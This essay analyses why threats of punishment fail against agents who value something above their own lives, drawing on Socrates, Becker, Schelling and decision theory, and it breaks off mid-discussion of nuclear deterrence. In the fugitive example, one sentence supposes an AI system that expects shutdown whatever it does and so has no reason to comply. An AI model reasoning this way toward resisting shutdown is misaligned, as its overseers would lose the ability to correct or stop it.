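# Deterring those who value something more than their lives

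## How threats of punishment are meant to work

Deterrence prevents an act by making whoever might do it expect that doing it will turn out worse than refraining. Criminal law and much of military strategy rely on it. The usual method is a sanction, which is a penalty threatened or imposed for an act and can range from a small fine to death. Death is the most severe sanction because most people fear it more than anything else a court or an army can do to them. Some people do not, and the problem this creates for deterrence dates back at least to the trial of Socrates.

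In Plato's *Apology* (1914 translation), Socrates is on trial for his life in Athens. Anytus, one of his accusers, has told the jurors that they must put him to death, because otherwise their sons will practise what he teaches and come to ruin. Socrates imagines the jurors ignoring Anytus and offering to let him go if he gives up philosophy, with death as the penalty if they catch him at it again. He says he would refuse. He respects and loves the Athenians, but the god has commanded him to question people, and he will not change his conduct "even if I am to die many times over".

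Socrates argues that nobody knows whether death is bad, and that it might be the greatest of blessings, so to fear it is to claim knowledge one does not have. He adds that his accusers could kill him, banish him or take away his rights as a citizen, but that he would not count any of these as a great injury. He says he does know that it is evil to do wrong and to disobey someone better than himself. Giving up philosophy on the jury's orders would be such a wrong, so he will not do it to escape a penalty that may not be evil at all.

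The jurors' threat fails even though it is sound by ordinary standards. They have the power to carry it out, Socrates knows what they forbid, he believes them, and he can stay alive by stopping. We need a fairly exact account of how successful threats work before we can say what people who govern by threats can do about a *committed agent*, one that values at least one thing more than its own survival.

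### Certainty, speed and severity

The standard account goes back to the eighteenth century, when the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* that the certainty of punishment prevents crime better than its severity does. People fear even a small punishment if they cannot escape it, but they fear a terrible one less if they hope to escape it, especially when they have watched others go free. Beccaria also thought punishment should be prompt, because the shorter the gap between crime and penalty, the more firmly people associate the two, until they see the penalty as the crime's necessary effect. The punishment has only to exceed the good that the offender expects from the crime, and he called anything beyond that tyrannical.

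He also thought that making punishments harsher deters crime only up to a point. People get used to cruelty, so after a hundred years of cruel punishments, breaking on the wheel frightens them no more than prison once did. A human body can also suffer only so much, so a legislator who has already prescribed the worst punishment for one crime has no harsher one left for a greater crime.

Jeremy Bentham made much the same calculation but leaned towards heavier punishment. His first rule of proportion, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), is that the punishment must always be enough to outweigh the profit of the offence. The profit usually comes at once and for certain, while the punishment comes late or never, so the legislator has to make the punishment heavier to compensate. Bentham answered the objection that passion does not calculate by saying that "all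 men calculate", some less exactly than others, and he did not exempt even madmen. He did concede that the desire for money is the passion most given to calculation, so his argument applies better to forgers than to martyrs.

The economist Gary Becker turned all this into an explicit calculation in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted in 1974). He assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility is higher than what the same time and resources would bring in some other activity. Criminals, on this view, have the same basic motivation as everybody else and differ in their costs and benefits. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

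*EU* = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

where *p* is the chance of conviction, *Y* is the offender's gain (psychic as well as monetary), *f* is the punishment converted into money, and *U* is the value the offender puts on each result. Raising either *p* or *f* makes the offence less attractive.

Whether the certainty or the severity of punishment deters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. If the state doubles the chance of conviction and halves the punishment, the average loss stays the same, so any change in behaviour has to come from that attitude. Someone who enjoys risk would rather face a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 1,000 than a certain fine of 100, so certainty deters that person more. Severity has more effect on someone who dislikes risk. Judges commonly believed that certainty deters more, and Becker pointed out that if they were right, offenders must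 on the whole like risk. He cited two studies of seven felonies across American states that were consistent with this, though they date from the mid-1960s and concern ordinary crime.

Police and courts cost money, so if offenders were neutral about risk or disliked it, the cheapest way to deter them would be to catch very few and punish those few very severely. Becker suggested that this saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh penalties with a low chance of capture.

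### Denial, credibility and assurance

Strategists describe deterrence between states in nearly the same terms. Schaub (2009) writes in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* that an adversary compares the expected value of defying a demand with that of complying, and that a successful threat makes defiance the worse option. *Deterrence by punishment* does this by threatening a penalty after the act, such as a prison sentence for burglary. *Deterrence by denial* makes the act unlikely to achieve its aim, as a good lock does, so that it is not worth trying. Scholars have paid far more attention to punishment, but *Deterrence by Denial* argues that newer threats, including terrorist organisations and digital attacks, have shifted the balance towards denial.

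A threat also needs *credibility*: the agent has to believe that the threatener would really carry it out. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, was preoccupied with this problem. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), he observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. Announcing an intention does not make it real, and others may doubt even a real one. Schelling's remedy was to give up options in advance. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to expect it to fight. A threat can also be credible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Pedestrians who step out against the lights manage to stop trucks, for example, even though a collision would hurt them more than the drivers.

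A threat also depends on *assurance*, a less noticed promise, believed by the agent, that it will not be harmed if it refrains. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes that the speaker will not shoot if he stops. Without assurance, the threat gives the agent no reason to refrain. Schelling, for example, sometimes kept order among his children with the vague threat that he might get angry. The threat was making some impression on one child until another pointed out that he was already angry.

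Assurance is harder still when the aim is to make someone act, which Schelling coined the word "compellence" to describe. To deter, one can lay a minefield and wait, but to compel, one usually has to start doing harm and continue until the other side gives way. That takes a deadline, a clear statement of how much is enough, and some reason to believe that a second demand will not follow the first. Compellence can succeed, as it did in June 1945, when French troops were occupying a province in northern Italy against American wishes. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left. The French depended completely on those supplies, and the threat worked.

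Schelling noticed that making someone stop what he is already doing is partly a matter of compelling him rather than deterring him, because he has to change course and somebody has to decide when. The jury's imagined offer to Socrates is an example, since he would have to quit questioning people in Athens, which he had long been doing. This is a harder demand than a ban on something he had never tried, although nothing in his answer suggests that he would have accepted the easier one.

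### A model of the choice

A small model puts these pieces together. It needs five quantities:

- *b*, the value to the agent of succeeding in the act;
- *q*, the probability that the act succeeds;
- *s*, the loss the agent would suffer from the punishment;
- *p*, the chance of punishment if it acts;
- *r*, the chance of the same punishment if it refrains.

All of these are the agent's own estimates and values, which may be quite different from what the threatener supposes. Credibility is part of *p*: an agent that expects discovery but doubts that anyone will carry out the threat has a low *p*. Acting is worth *qb* − *ps* on average, and refraining is worth −*rs*. So the agent acts when

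*q* × *b* > (*p* − *r*) × *s*

This is a simplified version of Becker's calculation that leaves out attitudes to risk and adds *r*. Becker's closest equivalent to *r* is the frequency of "nuisance arrests", which he lists among the other influences on offending but does not develop. The right-hand side is the *marginal deterrence* of the threat, the extra reason to refrain that the threat adds to whatever the agent expects to suffer anyway.

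Suppose a trader is thinking of smuggling a cargo. Success would be worth 50 to him (*b* = 50), and he thinks its probability is 0.8 (*q* = 0.8). He would lose 100 if punished (*s* = 100), and he thinks the probability of punishment is 0.5 if he smuggles (*p* = 0.5) and zero if he does not (*r* = 0). The temptation is 40 and the deterrent is 50, so he does not smuggle.

Suppose the customs officers are careless or corrupt, and penalise one honest trader in five. Smuggling is no safer or more profitable, and the penalty is the same, but *r* is now 0.2. The deterrent falls to 0.3 × 100 = 30, and the trader smuggles. The tipping point in this example is *r* = 0.1, so a modest risk of undeserved punishment can make the threat fail.

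The authorities could deter him again by raising the penalty above about 133, but this remedy works less well as *r* rises. When *r* equals *p*, the right-hand side is zero however severe the punishment is, because the agent is just as likely to suffer it whatever he does. Only a believable promise to spare those who refrain can then restore deterrence. Schelling drew attention to a worse case, in which a government that expects an attack whatever it does may decide to strike first. If it thinks waiting is more dangerous than striking, *r* is larger than *p* and the threat gives it a reason to act.

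Beccaria wrote that very severe punishments lead people to commit further crimes to escape the penalty for the first. A robber who already faces death on the wheel loses little by killing a witness. Bentham's rules are meant to prevent this by grading punishments, so that at every stage an offender still has some reason to do less harm.

Denial works on the other side of the inequality, by reducing the value of the temptation. If better patrols cut the smuggler's chance of success below 0.6, the temptation is worth less than 30, and he gives up the plan even with *r* at 0.2. American military doctrine, as Schaub describes it, includes all three methods: denying benefits, imposing costs, and convincing the adversary that restraint will lead to an acceptable outcome. He says scholars have not thought through the benefits of restraint very well.

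### What the threatener has to control

All of this assumes that a large enough *s* is available. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling says that a threatener needs to know what an adversary treasures and what scares him, and that a threat of pure damage is useless against an unmanned vehicle. The threatener must be able to take away something the agent values more than the act. This is easy with the smuggler, since he wants money and the state can take money from him. The Athenian jury could take Socrates' life or his citizenship, but by his own account he would not have given up philosophy to keep either.

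Writers in law, political philosophy and international relations have given four main answers about what to do when people value something more than their lives. The first is that such people must be persuaded, because only a change of belief will alter their conduct. The second is to threaten whatever they do value, which might be their reputation, their family or the cause itself. The third is to detain them or make the act impossible instead of trying to influence their choice, because, as Bentham had already argued, a punishment too weak to outweigh the offence inflicts pain for nothing. The fourth is a warning that threatening a sacred value, one its holder refuses to trade for money or other material goods, can harden the commitment the threat was meant to break.

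## Why a threat fails when something matters more than survival

A threat of death can fail for at least six reasons. They are hard to tell apart from outside, because in every case the state makes its threat and the agent goes ahead anyway. In the model of the choice, the agent acts when the temptation is larger than the deterrent:

*q* × *b* > (*p* − *r*) × *s*

In each failure, the left-hand side is larger for a different reason, and a different remedy is possible. A harsher penalty of the same kind does not help in any of these cases.

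### The worst penalty is not bad enough

Suppose a rebel would lose 100 by dying and her cause is worth 300 to her, so she would give her life if that were certain to make the cause succeed. She thinks an attack has an even chance of success (*q* = 0.5), so the temptation is 150. If the state is certain to kill her if she attacks and certain to leave her alone if she does not, then *p* − *r* is 1 and the deterrent is 100. She attacks because the temptation is greater than the deterrent. The state cannot increase the deterrent, because her death is already certain if she attacks.

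With these values, certain death deters her only if her chance of success is below *s*/*b*, or one in three. If the cause were worth 1,000 to her, her chance would have to be below one in ten.

Denial can make the threat effective against her again. If better security cuts *q* to 0.3, the temptation falls to 90, and death deters her once *p* − *r* exceeds 0.9, which is still hard for a police force to achieve. At *q* = 0.2, the temptation is 60, and *p* − *r* has to exceed only 0.6. Denial and punishment work together here, because a threat too weak to stop an attack with good prospects may be enough once the attack is less likely to succeed.

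She might also come to think that an attack could hurt the cause. Say there is a 0.5 chance that it sets the cause back by 200, perhaps because supporters leave in disgust. That reduces the temptation by 100, to 50, so with *r* at zero, the threat of death deters her once *p* exceeds 0.5. If the setback were 300, the temptation would fall to zero and even a slight risk of death would deter her.

### The cause has absolute priority

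Some people would object to the number 300 and say that no number is right, because nothing that happens to them could weigh against their faith or their country. Philosophers call this *lexical priority*, a term that John Rawls introduced. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, illustrates it with the view that killing one innocent person is worse than giving any number of people a mild headache, because headaches never add up to a death.

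Modeling something that matters more than survival as having infinite value gives absurd results. Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three medicines that all cure a fatal disease. The first has a one in five chance of killing the patient, the second one in a hundred, and the third one in a hundred million. If death is infinitely bad, all three choices are infinitely bad, and the doctor has no reason to avoid the first. Similarly, a rebel whose cause had infinite value would have no reason to prefer a plan that will probably succeed over one that almost certainly won't.

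Smith's alternative is to give each option two scores and compare them as a dictionary orders words. The second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. For someone whose country comes first, the first score is the country's chance of independence and the second is his own survival. Here are the scores for a nationalist deciding whether to attack:

| Option | Chance of independence | Chance that he survives |
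|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.100 | 1 |
| Attack, with no threat against him | 0.120 | 1 |
| Attack, when the penalty is certain death | 0.120 | 0 |
| Attack, when the state will ban his party in response | 0.099 | 1 |

An attacker who values independence above his own life attacks whether he faces no threat or certain death. The death threat changes only his chance of survival, and he decides by the chance of independence first. He would still attack if doing so raised that chance only from 0.100 to 0.1001.

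A man who values independence more than his life will not attack if the state would respond by banning his party, because independence would then be slightly less likely than if he had done nothing. He would hold back even if his comrades were going to shoot him for refusing to attack.

So an agent committed to an outcome ignores every threat to its life, but yields to any threat that makes acting even slightly worse for the cause than not acting. A reprisal that cut the chance from 0.120 to 0.101 would not stop the nationalist, because acting would still leave his cause better off than not acting.

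Partial denial, which helped with the rebel, does not work on him either. Security measures that remove nine-tenths of the benefit of an attack do not change his decision. If they remove all of it, attacking does no more for what he values most than holding back does, so he chooses the option that better protects his life. An ordinary threat of death then deters him as it would a smuggler.

Nobody follows such a ranking quite this strictly. If the nationalist did, he would never spend an evening with his children when handing out leaflets would raise the chance of independence by one in a billion. Smith discusses the same difficulty with lives and headaches. Driving to the pharmacy to cure a friend's headache carries a tiny risk of killing someone, and if lives always come before headaches, that risk alone is enough to rule out the drive.

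Smith's repair builds on a proposal by the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach that the agent may ignore any result whose probability is below some small threshold. If an attack is the nationalist's only route to independence, the state only has to make success so unlikely that he ignores it, rather than impossible. His survival then matters to his choice again. The threshold also helps him, because he can ignore a very unlikely reprisal against the cause. Smith admits that thresholds cause problems. If one pill in a pile of ten million is poisoned, someone who ignores tiny risks may give a friend a pill from the pile for a headache. Governments also face a practical problem, because they don't know the agent's threshold, and the agent may not know it either.

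### Refusing whatever follows

The nationalist can be compared with a believer whose governor orders her to renounce her faith. The believer is committed to the rule that she must never renounce her faith, which is different from wanting the faith to flourish or wanting as few people as possible to give it up.

Suppose a governor threatens to kill a believer unless she renounces her faith, and she refuses. He then says that unless she renounces, he will burn down the temple and force ten other believers to renounce in her place. If she wanted the fewest possible renunciations, she would give in, because one is fewer than ten. She refuses again because her rule applies only to her own acts, and the burning and forcing would be the governor's.

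Two scores can also describe the believer. The first is −1 if she renounces and 0 if she does not. The second covers her life, the temple and the other ten believers. Renouncing therefore gives (−1, *x*) and refusing gives (0, *y*), and she refuses whatever *x* and *y* are. A threat changes the consequences of a choice, so the governor can change *y* as much as he likes without affecting her decision. Only she can change her first score, whereas other people can change the nationalist's because it is a fact about the world.

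The most important distinction among people who do not fear death is between those committed to an outcome and those committed to a rule. Someone committed to an outcome will not yield to threats to his life but may yield very easily to threats to his cause. Someone committed to a rule yields to neither. Socrates, like the believer, was committed to a rule, since he would not disobey the god whatever the jury did. Smith also mentions Kant, who seems to have held that one may never lie, even to protect others from harm, and Starkie, who held in 1824 that it is always wrong to convict an innocent person deliberately, however many guilty people one could convict by doing so. A judge who agreed with Starkie would not convict an innocent person even if someone threatened to release a hundred murderers.

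It is debatable whether the two scores capture the believer's reasons. As Smith notes, she might agree that ten renunciations are worse than one and still think it wrong to renounce, because acting rightly does not always mean making the total as good as possible. Decision theory can reproduce her choices whether or not it captures her reasons for them. That may be enough for the governor, who is interested in her choices.

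A rule that someone values more than survival covers only some acts, so a threatener can instead demand something the rule allows, such as a tax. If a preacher's rule is to preach whenever she can, he can stop her preaching by locking her up alone, and she will not have broken the rule.

The threatener can also make his demand vague. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that absolute duties run into trouble when a duty only probably applies, and that theories containing them risk becoming irrelevant or absurdly demanding. People who believe in absolute duties often want a view between these extremes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes one in which good consequences can justify a small enough risk of breaking a duty but not a large one. This is hard to model, because if some amount of good outweighs a small risk, it seems that a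 larger amount should outweigh a larger risk.

A believer who holds this view might sign an ambiguous oath to save her life if she thinks there is only a one in a hundred chance that it counts as renunciation. If the wording is clear enough, she will refuse, and a worse threat will not make her sign.

A government that knows only that someone is willing to die cannot tell which kind of commitment it is facing. It would learn more from whether that person has ever called off an action because it would hurt the cause. A militant who postpones an attack because the public mood is wrong is thinking about outcomes. A refusal of money is weaker evidence. Psychologists test for sacred values by offering people a trade, but a sacred value could rest on either kind of commitment. Many people probably have both kinds, such as a nationalist who may do anything to win independence except kill a child.

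### The agent wants the penalty

The rebel and the nationalist would both rather live, but a would-be martyr sees death at the state's hands as a gain. This makes *s* negative, so a greater chance of punishment gives him more reason to act.

Suppose he values such a death at 40 more than going on living (*s* = −40). The attack would bring him 10 on average and cost him 20 in money and effort, so it is worth −10 to him apart from the penalty. He does not attack if there is no chance of punishment. With *p* at 0.2, the prospect of martyrdom adds 8, which is too little to change his decision. With *p* at 0.5 it adds 20, and he attacks. The threshold is *p* = 0.25, so an improvement in policing that raises *p* from below that level to above it would lead him to attack.

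*Warmongers, Martyrs, and Madmen versus the Hobbesian Laws of Nature* (Cohen, 2002) lists some of what martyrs may gain. They may enjoy knowing that their lives will end in the brutal destruction of their enemies. Their families and friends may gain reputation and sometimes money. They may also expect a reward in an afterlife.

These gains enter the model at different points. Destroying the enemy is part of *b*, the value of success, and does not by itself make death welcome, but a reward that comes only through dying can do so. Cohen adds that in some religious views martyrdom happens to believers and is not something they seek. Someone who holds such a view may be glad to die for the faith without having a reason to provoke the authorities.

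The obvious remedy is a different penalty, which for the would-be martyr can be milder than death and still deter him better. Suppose he regards twenty years in an obscure prison as a loss of 30. The threat of prison then gives him no reason to attack, however likely prison is. If the attack were worth +10 to him instead of −10, prison would deter him once *p* passed one-third, while execution would only encourage him.

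Unlike him, some people who are willing to die can still be deterred by a threat of death. The rebel in the ceiling case, whose chance of success is down to 0.3, responds to the threat if death is likely enough. If a state mistook her for a martyr and dropped the threat, it would remove the only thing holding her back.

### The agent expects the worst anyway

A threat can also fail against someone who fears death as much as anybody, if complying would not make him safer. Take a fugitive who would lose 100 by dying and thinks the police will kill him with probability 0.9 whether he surrenders or shoots. Shooting has a 0.2 chance of getting him something worth 10, so the temptation is only 2. But shooting does not raise his estimated risk of death, so the deterrent is zero and he shoots. If a believable promise lowered his estimated risk of being killed after surrendering to 0.85, the deterrent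 would be 0.05 × 100, or 5, and he would surrender, though he would still think he was likely to die. The arithmetic would be the same for an AI system that expected its developers to shut it down whatever it did.

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), the economist George Stigler asked why society does not punish every offense as harshly as possible, since making punishment more severe is often cheap. Execution, for example, costs less than a long prison term. Becker had answered that society should count the offender's gain as a benefit, but Stigler doubted that society places any positive value on what people get out of murder or arson. His own answer was marginal deterrence. A thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Similarly, if the state executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, someone who has committed the assault has no further punishment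 to fear for murder.

Becker's formula supports this. If *p* and *f* stay the same however much a thief takes, his expected utility always rises with *Y*, the size of the haul. Suppose he values his hand at 10,000 dollars, has a 0.3 chance of conviction whatever he steals, and keeps the money either way. His expected penalty is 3,000 dollars. A five-dollar theft leaves him 2,995 dollars worse off on average, but a 5,000-dollar theft leaves him 2,000 dollars better off, so the law deters only the small theft.

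Stigler proposed making expected penalties rise with the expected gain, so that an offender is never better off committing a larger offence instead of a smaller one. The state can do part of this without changing the penalties themselves, by more tenaciously pursuing people who commit larger crimes. Stigler also noted that convicting innocent people encourages crime, just as the careless customs officers encouraged the smuggler.

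The idea predates both Stigler and Beccaria's robber who kills a witness. Freakonomics traces it to Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), which points out that a thief who already faces death is safer if he kills his victim, because he is then harder to catch. Suppose he thinks his chance of execution is 0.3 if he kills the victim and 0.5 if he does not. Then *p* − *r* is −0.2, so the death penalty for theft has given him a reason to kill.

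Even a movement full of committed people may include frightened recruits who would go home if offered a believable pardon. If the government makes membership alone a capital crime, such a recruit has no more to lose by planting a bomb. A believable pardon and penalties that rise with the seriousness of the crime would work on him, but not on the believer or the nationalist, who do not weigh their own lives.

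### The penalty touches nothing the agent values

Sometimes *s* is zero. If a court fines a hermit who does not care about money, the right-hand side stays at zero even if the court raises the fine and collects it every time. The judge may well have estimated *s* at 100 by imagining how he would feel about the fine himself.

Mattox, in *When Deterrence Simply Will Not Work*, illustrates this with the biblical story of Job. Satan bets that Job will curse God if he loses everything. God lets Satan take Job's livestock, children and health, but not his life, and Job still refuses to curse God. Mattox concludes that deterrence requires finding out what the other side "essentially values" and credibly threatening to take it away. If that is impossible, he thinks four options remain, from nicest to nastiest: make the other side an ally, put up with what it does, restrain or contain it, or destroy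 it.

Job is an odd example of someone unaffected by loss. He tears his cloak and shaves his head when he hears that his children are dead, so *s* must be very large. But he will not give up his integrity, and Satan cannot take it from him because only Job can surrender it. This makes him much more like the believer with a rule than the hermit with a fine. If a threat affects nothing an agent values, the threatener can look for something better to threaten, but in Job's case there was nothing better.

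Mattox thinks few people are like Job, and that almost every person or group has something it would change its behaviour to avoid losing. He may be right, but the story of Job cannot show it. Mattox also observes that deterrence presumably works only while the other side hopes to keep what it values. Satan took nearly everything from Job at the start, which left very little to threaten him with.

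### Are such preferences irrational?

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, gives no grounds for saying that someone who prefers something to staying alive has made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls it a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. Its test is whether a person's preferences fit together.

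John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version sets this out in four axioms. *Completeness* means that the person can compare any two options. *Transitivity* means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. *Independence* means that if two gambles share a possible result with the same probability, that result doesn't affect which gamble she prefers. Neither these three nor the fourth axiom, *continuity*, requires her to rank survival first. The rebel whose cause is worth 300, the would-be martyr, the fugitive and the hermit can each satisfy all four.

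Agents with absolute priorities violate continuity, which requires that if a person prefers C to B and B to A, there is some gamble between C and A that she likes exactly as much as getting B for certain. For a nationalist who puts independence above his own life, C is independence with him alive to see it, B is independence with him dead, and A is continued subjection with him alive. Continuity requires that he accept some risk of subjection, however tiny, to stay alive, but he will not accept any.

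If he did accept some risk, his cause would have a finite value and he would be like the rebel, perhaps with a cause worth a million instead of 300. Certain death would still not deter him from a promising attack, but it would deter him from one that was unpromising enough, since *s*/*b* would be small but not zero. Continuity therefore means that denial need not be perfect for a threat of death to work, even if people don't fear death more than anything else.

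Whether rational people must satisfy continuity is disputed. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death for ten dollars, yet they would cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. This suggests that most of us put a finite price on our lives without noticing. It does not show that someone who really refused every such risk would be irrational. As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz put it in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, taking a tiny risk for a small gain may be reasonable, but the question is whether refusing it must be unreasonable.

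Someone who gives up only continuity still has quite orderly preferences. Smith cites a result that a list of scores in dictionary order can represent any preferences that satisfy the other three axioms. Such preferences are transitive. The standard argument against intransitive preferences is that someone who has them can be led to accept a circle of trades that leaves her poorer, so it does not apply to the nationalist.

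A better objection applies when the thing at stake comes in degrees. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, considers someone who wants as much as possible of something like lifetime income. This person ranks the possible results from worst to best and accepts continuity for neighbouring ones, meaning that she would give up the second-best result for a good enough chance of the best and some risk of the third-best. She also thinks that better odds can make up for a slightly worse bad result. She can then replace the third-best result in the gamble with the fourth-best, then the fifth-best, and so on, improving the odds at each step. If indifference carries over from one step to the next, she ends up willing to risk the worst result for a tiny improvement, which she said she would never do.

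She can avoid this by drawing a line below which results count as catastrophes and refusing the trade-off there. Stefánsson shows that this is consistent. The believer's line is clear, because she either renounces her faith or does not. A nationalist who wants as much autonomy as possible, but only slightly minds having slightly less, would find it harder to say where his line is.

Another attempt to condemn the martyr goes back to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who based political order largely on the fear of death. Hobbes thought that reason leads everyone to the "laws of nature", rules for living in peace, because peace keeps people alive. But he also thought that outside political society each person judges which reasons should govern his own conduct, and he compared thoughts to scouts that find the way to whatever a person desires. If reason serves desire in this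 way, how can it object to a desire that ranks something above survival?

Cohen raises the question mainly about people who seek glory and sets aside the complications of martyrdom, though martyrs pose much the same difficulty for Hobbes. Hobbes must either show that seeking glory is against reason or explain why the reasoning of people who do not value peace does not count against his laws. The philosopher Jean Hampton tried the first approach, arguing that vindictive glory is self-defeating because it uses violence to inflate a person's sense of his own worth. Cohen accepts this argument for people who want glory as a means to something else, but not for people who want it for its own sake.

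The other reply is that the laws bind most people. David Boonin-Vail reads Hobbes as assuming only that most people, most of the time, regard their own death as the greatest evil. That assumption may be enough to run a state, but it provides no argument against people who think something else is worse than death.

Meyers (2013), in *Hobbes and the Rationality of Self-Preservation*, replies on Hobbes's behalf that glory after death cannot be good for anyone. On this view, something is good for a person only if it satisfies a desire about her own life that she still has at the time. The dead have no desires, so it is irrational to prefer posthumous glory to survival.

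The argument has some force against a person who wants to be famous, although Hobbes allowed that people enjoy looking forward to fame after death. It has much less force against the nationalist. He wants his country to be independent, which is not a desire about his own life, and he need not think independence will benefit him after he dies. To condemn him, Meyers would also have to show that it is irrational to care about anything except one's own good, in which case a parent who dies for a child would be irrational too.

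Even a successful argument that martyrs are irrational would leave the threat as weak as before, because the numbers in the inequality represent what they actually value.

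## When being beyond threats is an advantage

Nobody gains by threatening a person who will certainly ignore the threat. The threatener must either carry it out, at some loss, or back down, which makes the next threat less believable. Not caring about death can therefore help someone stay alive, because anyone who foresees this will leave them alone.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, applied the same reasoning to many other ways of being unable to respond to a threat. He argued that being irrational, badly informed or out of reach can help against an extortionist. A rich man could protect his money by drugging himself or breaking the hand he uses to sign cheques. Schelling had also heard that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate values that make them hard to discipline, such as not minding injury. A patient who might really cut open a vein can also make threats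 of his own.

Some institutions give this protection to people who are as easily frightened as anyone else. A secret ballot stops voters from proving how they voted, so a thug cannot base punishment on their votes. In the model of the choice, *p* equals *r*. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) mentions the time lock on a bank vault. The lock stops a manager from opening the vault, even if he has a gun to his head and is desperate to comply. Threatening him is as unrewarding as threatening a believer who would rather die than renounce her faith.

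The threatener has to know this before making the threat. A robber who learns about the lock only after drawing his gun may shoot anyway. Schelling advises people to show their obstinacy before the other side commits to a threat, because showing it afterwards does no good.

### How many committed people it takes

A threatener often faces many people at once and cannot tell which of them are committed. Take a governor who wants to silence the 100 preachers in his province. If he does nothing, they all preach. If he threatens them with prison, the ordinary preachers stop and the committed ones carry on. Each preacher who stops is worth *G* to him, and each one he has to imprison costs him *k* in guards, trials and riots. Assume for now that he always carries out his threats and gets nothing out of imprisoning anyone. If *c* is the share of preachers who are committed, the threat brings him,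 per preacher,

(1 − *c*) × *G* − *c* × *k*

This is positive only if *c* is below *G* / (*G* + *k*). With *G* = 10 and *k* = 40, the threshold is 0.2. If 10 preachers are committed, the governor gains 900 from the others' silence and spends 400 on prison, for a net gain of 500. With 20 committed preachers he breaks even, and with 30 he loses 500.

So 30 committed preachers protect the other 70, who would have stopped at the first threat. If only ten are committed, they go to prison, because the governor cannot tell them apart from the 90 who are worth threatening.

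The threshold depends heavily on *k*, the governor's loss from punishing each preacher. If riots push *k* up to 90, ten committed preachers are enough to make the threat not worth making. If *k* falls to 10, it takes 50. Being beyond threats doesn't protect preachers from a governor who gains more than he loses by keeping them locked up. He would imprison the committed ones even if they were the only preachers in the province.

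### Real and feigned commitment

The ten committed preachers want the governor to know who they are. Suppose they publicly swear never to stop preaching, and he decides to leave oath-takers alone. Ordinary preachers now have a reason to swear too, and 40 of them can do so safely. One in five of the 50 oath-takers is then committed, so the governor would gain nothing overall by threatening them. If one more ordinary preacher swears, threatening them becomes worthwhile again. If all 90 ordinary preachers swear, he can't use the oath to tell who is committed, and he threatens everybody. Political leaders who feign recklessness in a crisis face the same limit, since pretending works only while enough of the leaders who act recklessly really are reckless.

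Swearing an oath takes so little that almost anyone can do it. A sign that requires a larger sacrifice may separate committed preachers from ordinary ones. Suppose freedom from the threat is worth 30 to an ordinary preacher and 60 to a committed one. If the governor exempts only preachers who have given away property worth 40 to them, the committed ones will give it away and the others won't. Any required sacrifice worth between 30 and 60 would also separate them.

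Resolve is also hard to fake, because it is generally easier to convince people of something true than of something false. Schelling observes that a man at the door who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A person who wants others to believe in his resolve may therefore do best to make it real. Schelling gives the example of a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract, he really will refuse a higher price. However, the seller can pay the third party a little to cancel the bet.

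A preacher could do something similar by attacking the governor so publicly that recanting would disgrace the preacher for good. He may have only pretended at first to prefer prison to recanting, but if the disgrace would now be worse for him than prison, he really will go to prison, and the governor would be wrong to assume he is bluffing.

Reputation works in much the same way. Schelling points out that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen, because it has to think about future accidents. Reputation has this effect only if others learn who gave way, because otherwise giving way does not damage it.

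The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 how a small doubt about what type of person someone is can sustain a strong reputation. For example, suppose two governors rule the preachers in turn, one preacher in ten is committed, and the second governor knows who defied the first. An ordinary preacher gains 30 from preaching and loses 50 from a spell in prison, so he would normally give in. Defying the first governor leaves him with a net loss of 20, but the second governor may then think he is committed and leave him alone, which gains him 30.

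If every ordinary preacher reasoned this way, defiance would not show who was committed. Suppose instead that 40 of the 90 defy the first governor. With the ten committed preachers, that makes 50 defiers, one in five of them committed, and the second governor does equally well whether or not he threatens them. If he leaves them alone two times in three, the ordinary defiers gain 20 on average, which makes up for what they lost. The first governor foresees that half the preachers would defy him, though only a tenth are committed, and that he would lose 1,500 more from a threat than he gained. He therefore makes no threat. Threats begin only under his successor, when ordinary preachers no longer have a future reputation to protect.

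This works for prison but not for execution, because a dead person can't benefit from a reputation. Where the penalty is death, the reputation has to belong to a group that outlives its members, such as a family or a sect.

### What to do when the threat has failed

So far the governor has always carried out his threats, but it is not obvious why he would. Once a committed preacher has given his sermon, imprisoning him costs 40 and does not undo it. Letting him go saves the 40 but shows the other preachers that the threat is empty. As long as the silence of 90 ordinary preachers is worth 900, it makes sense to make ten arrests. If the governor is about to leave the province for good, the arrests no longer make sense, and preachers who know his departure date may guess that he won't make them.

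Philosophers have argued about this mainly in connection with nuclear weapons, because after a nuclear war there may be nobody left to deter. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and might wipe out the human race. But forming the intention will very probably prevent the attack, and then nobody dies. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

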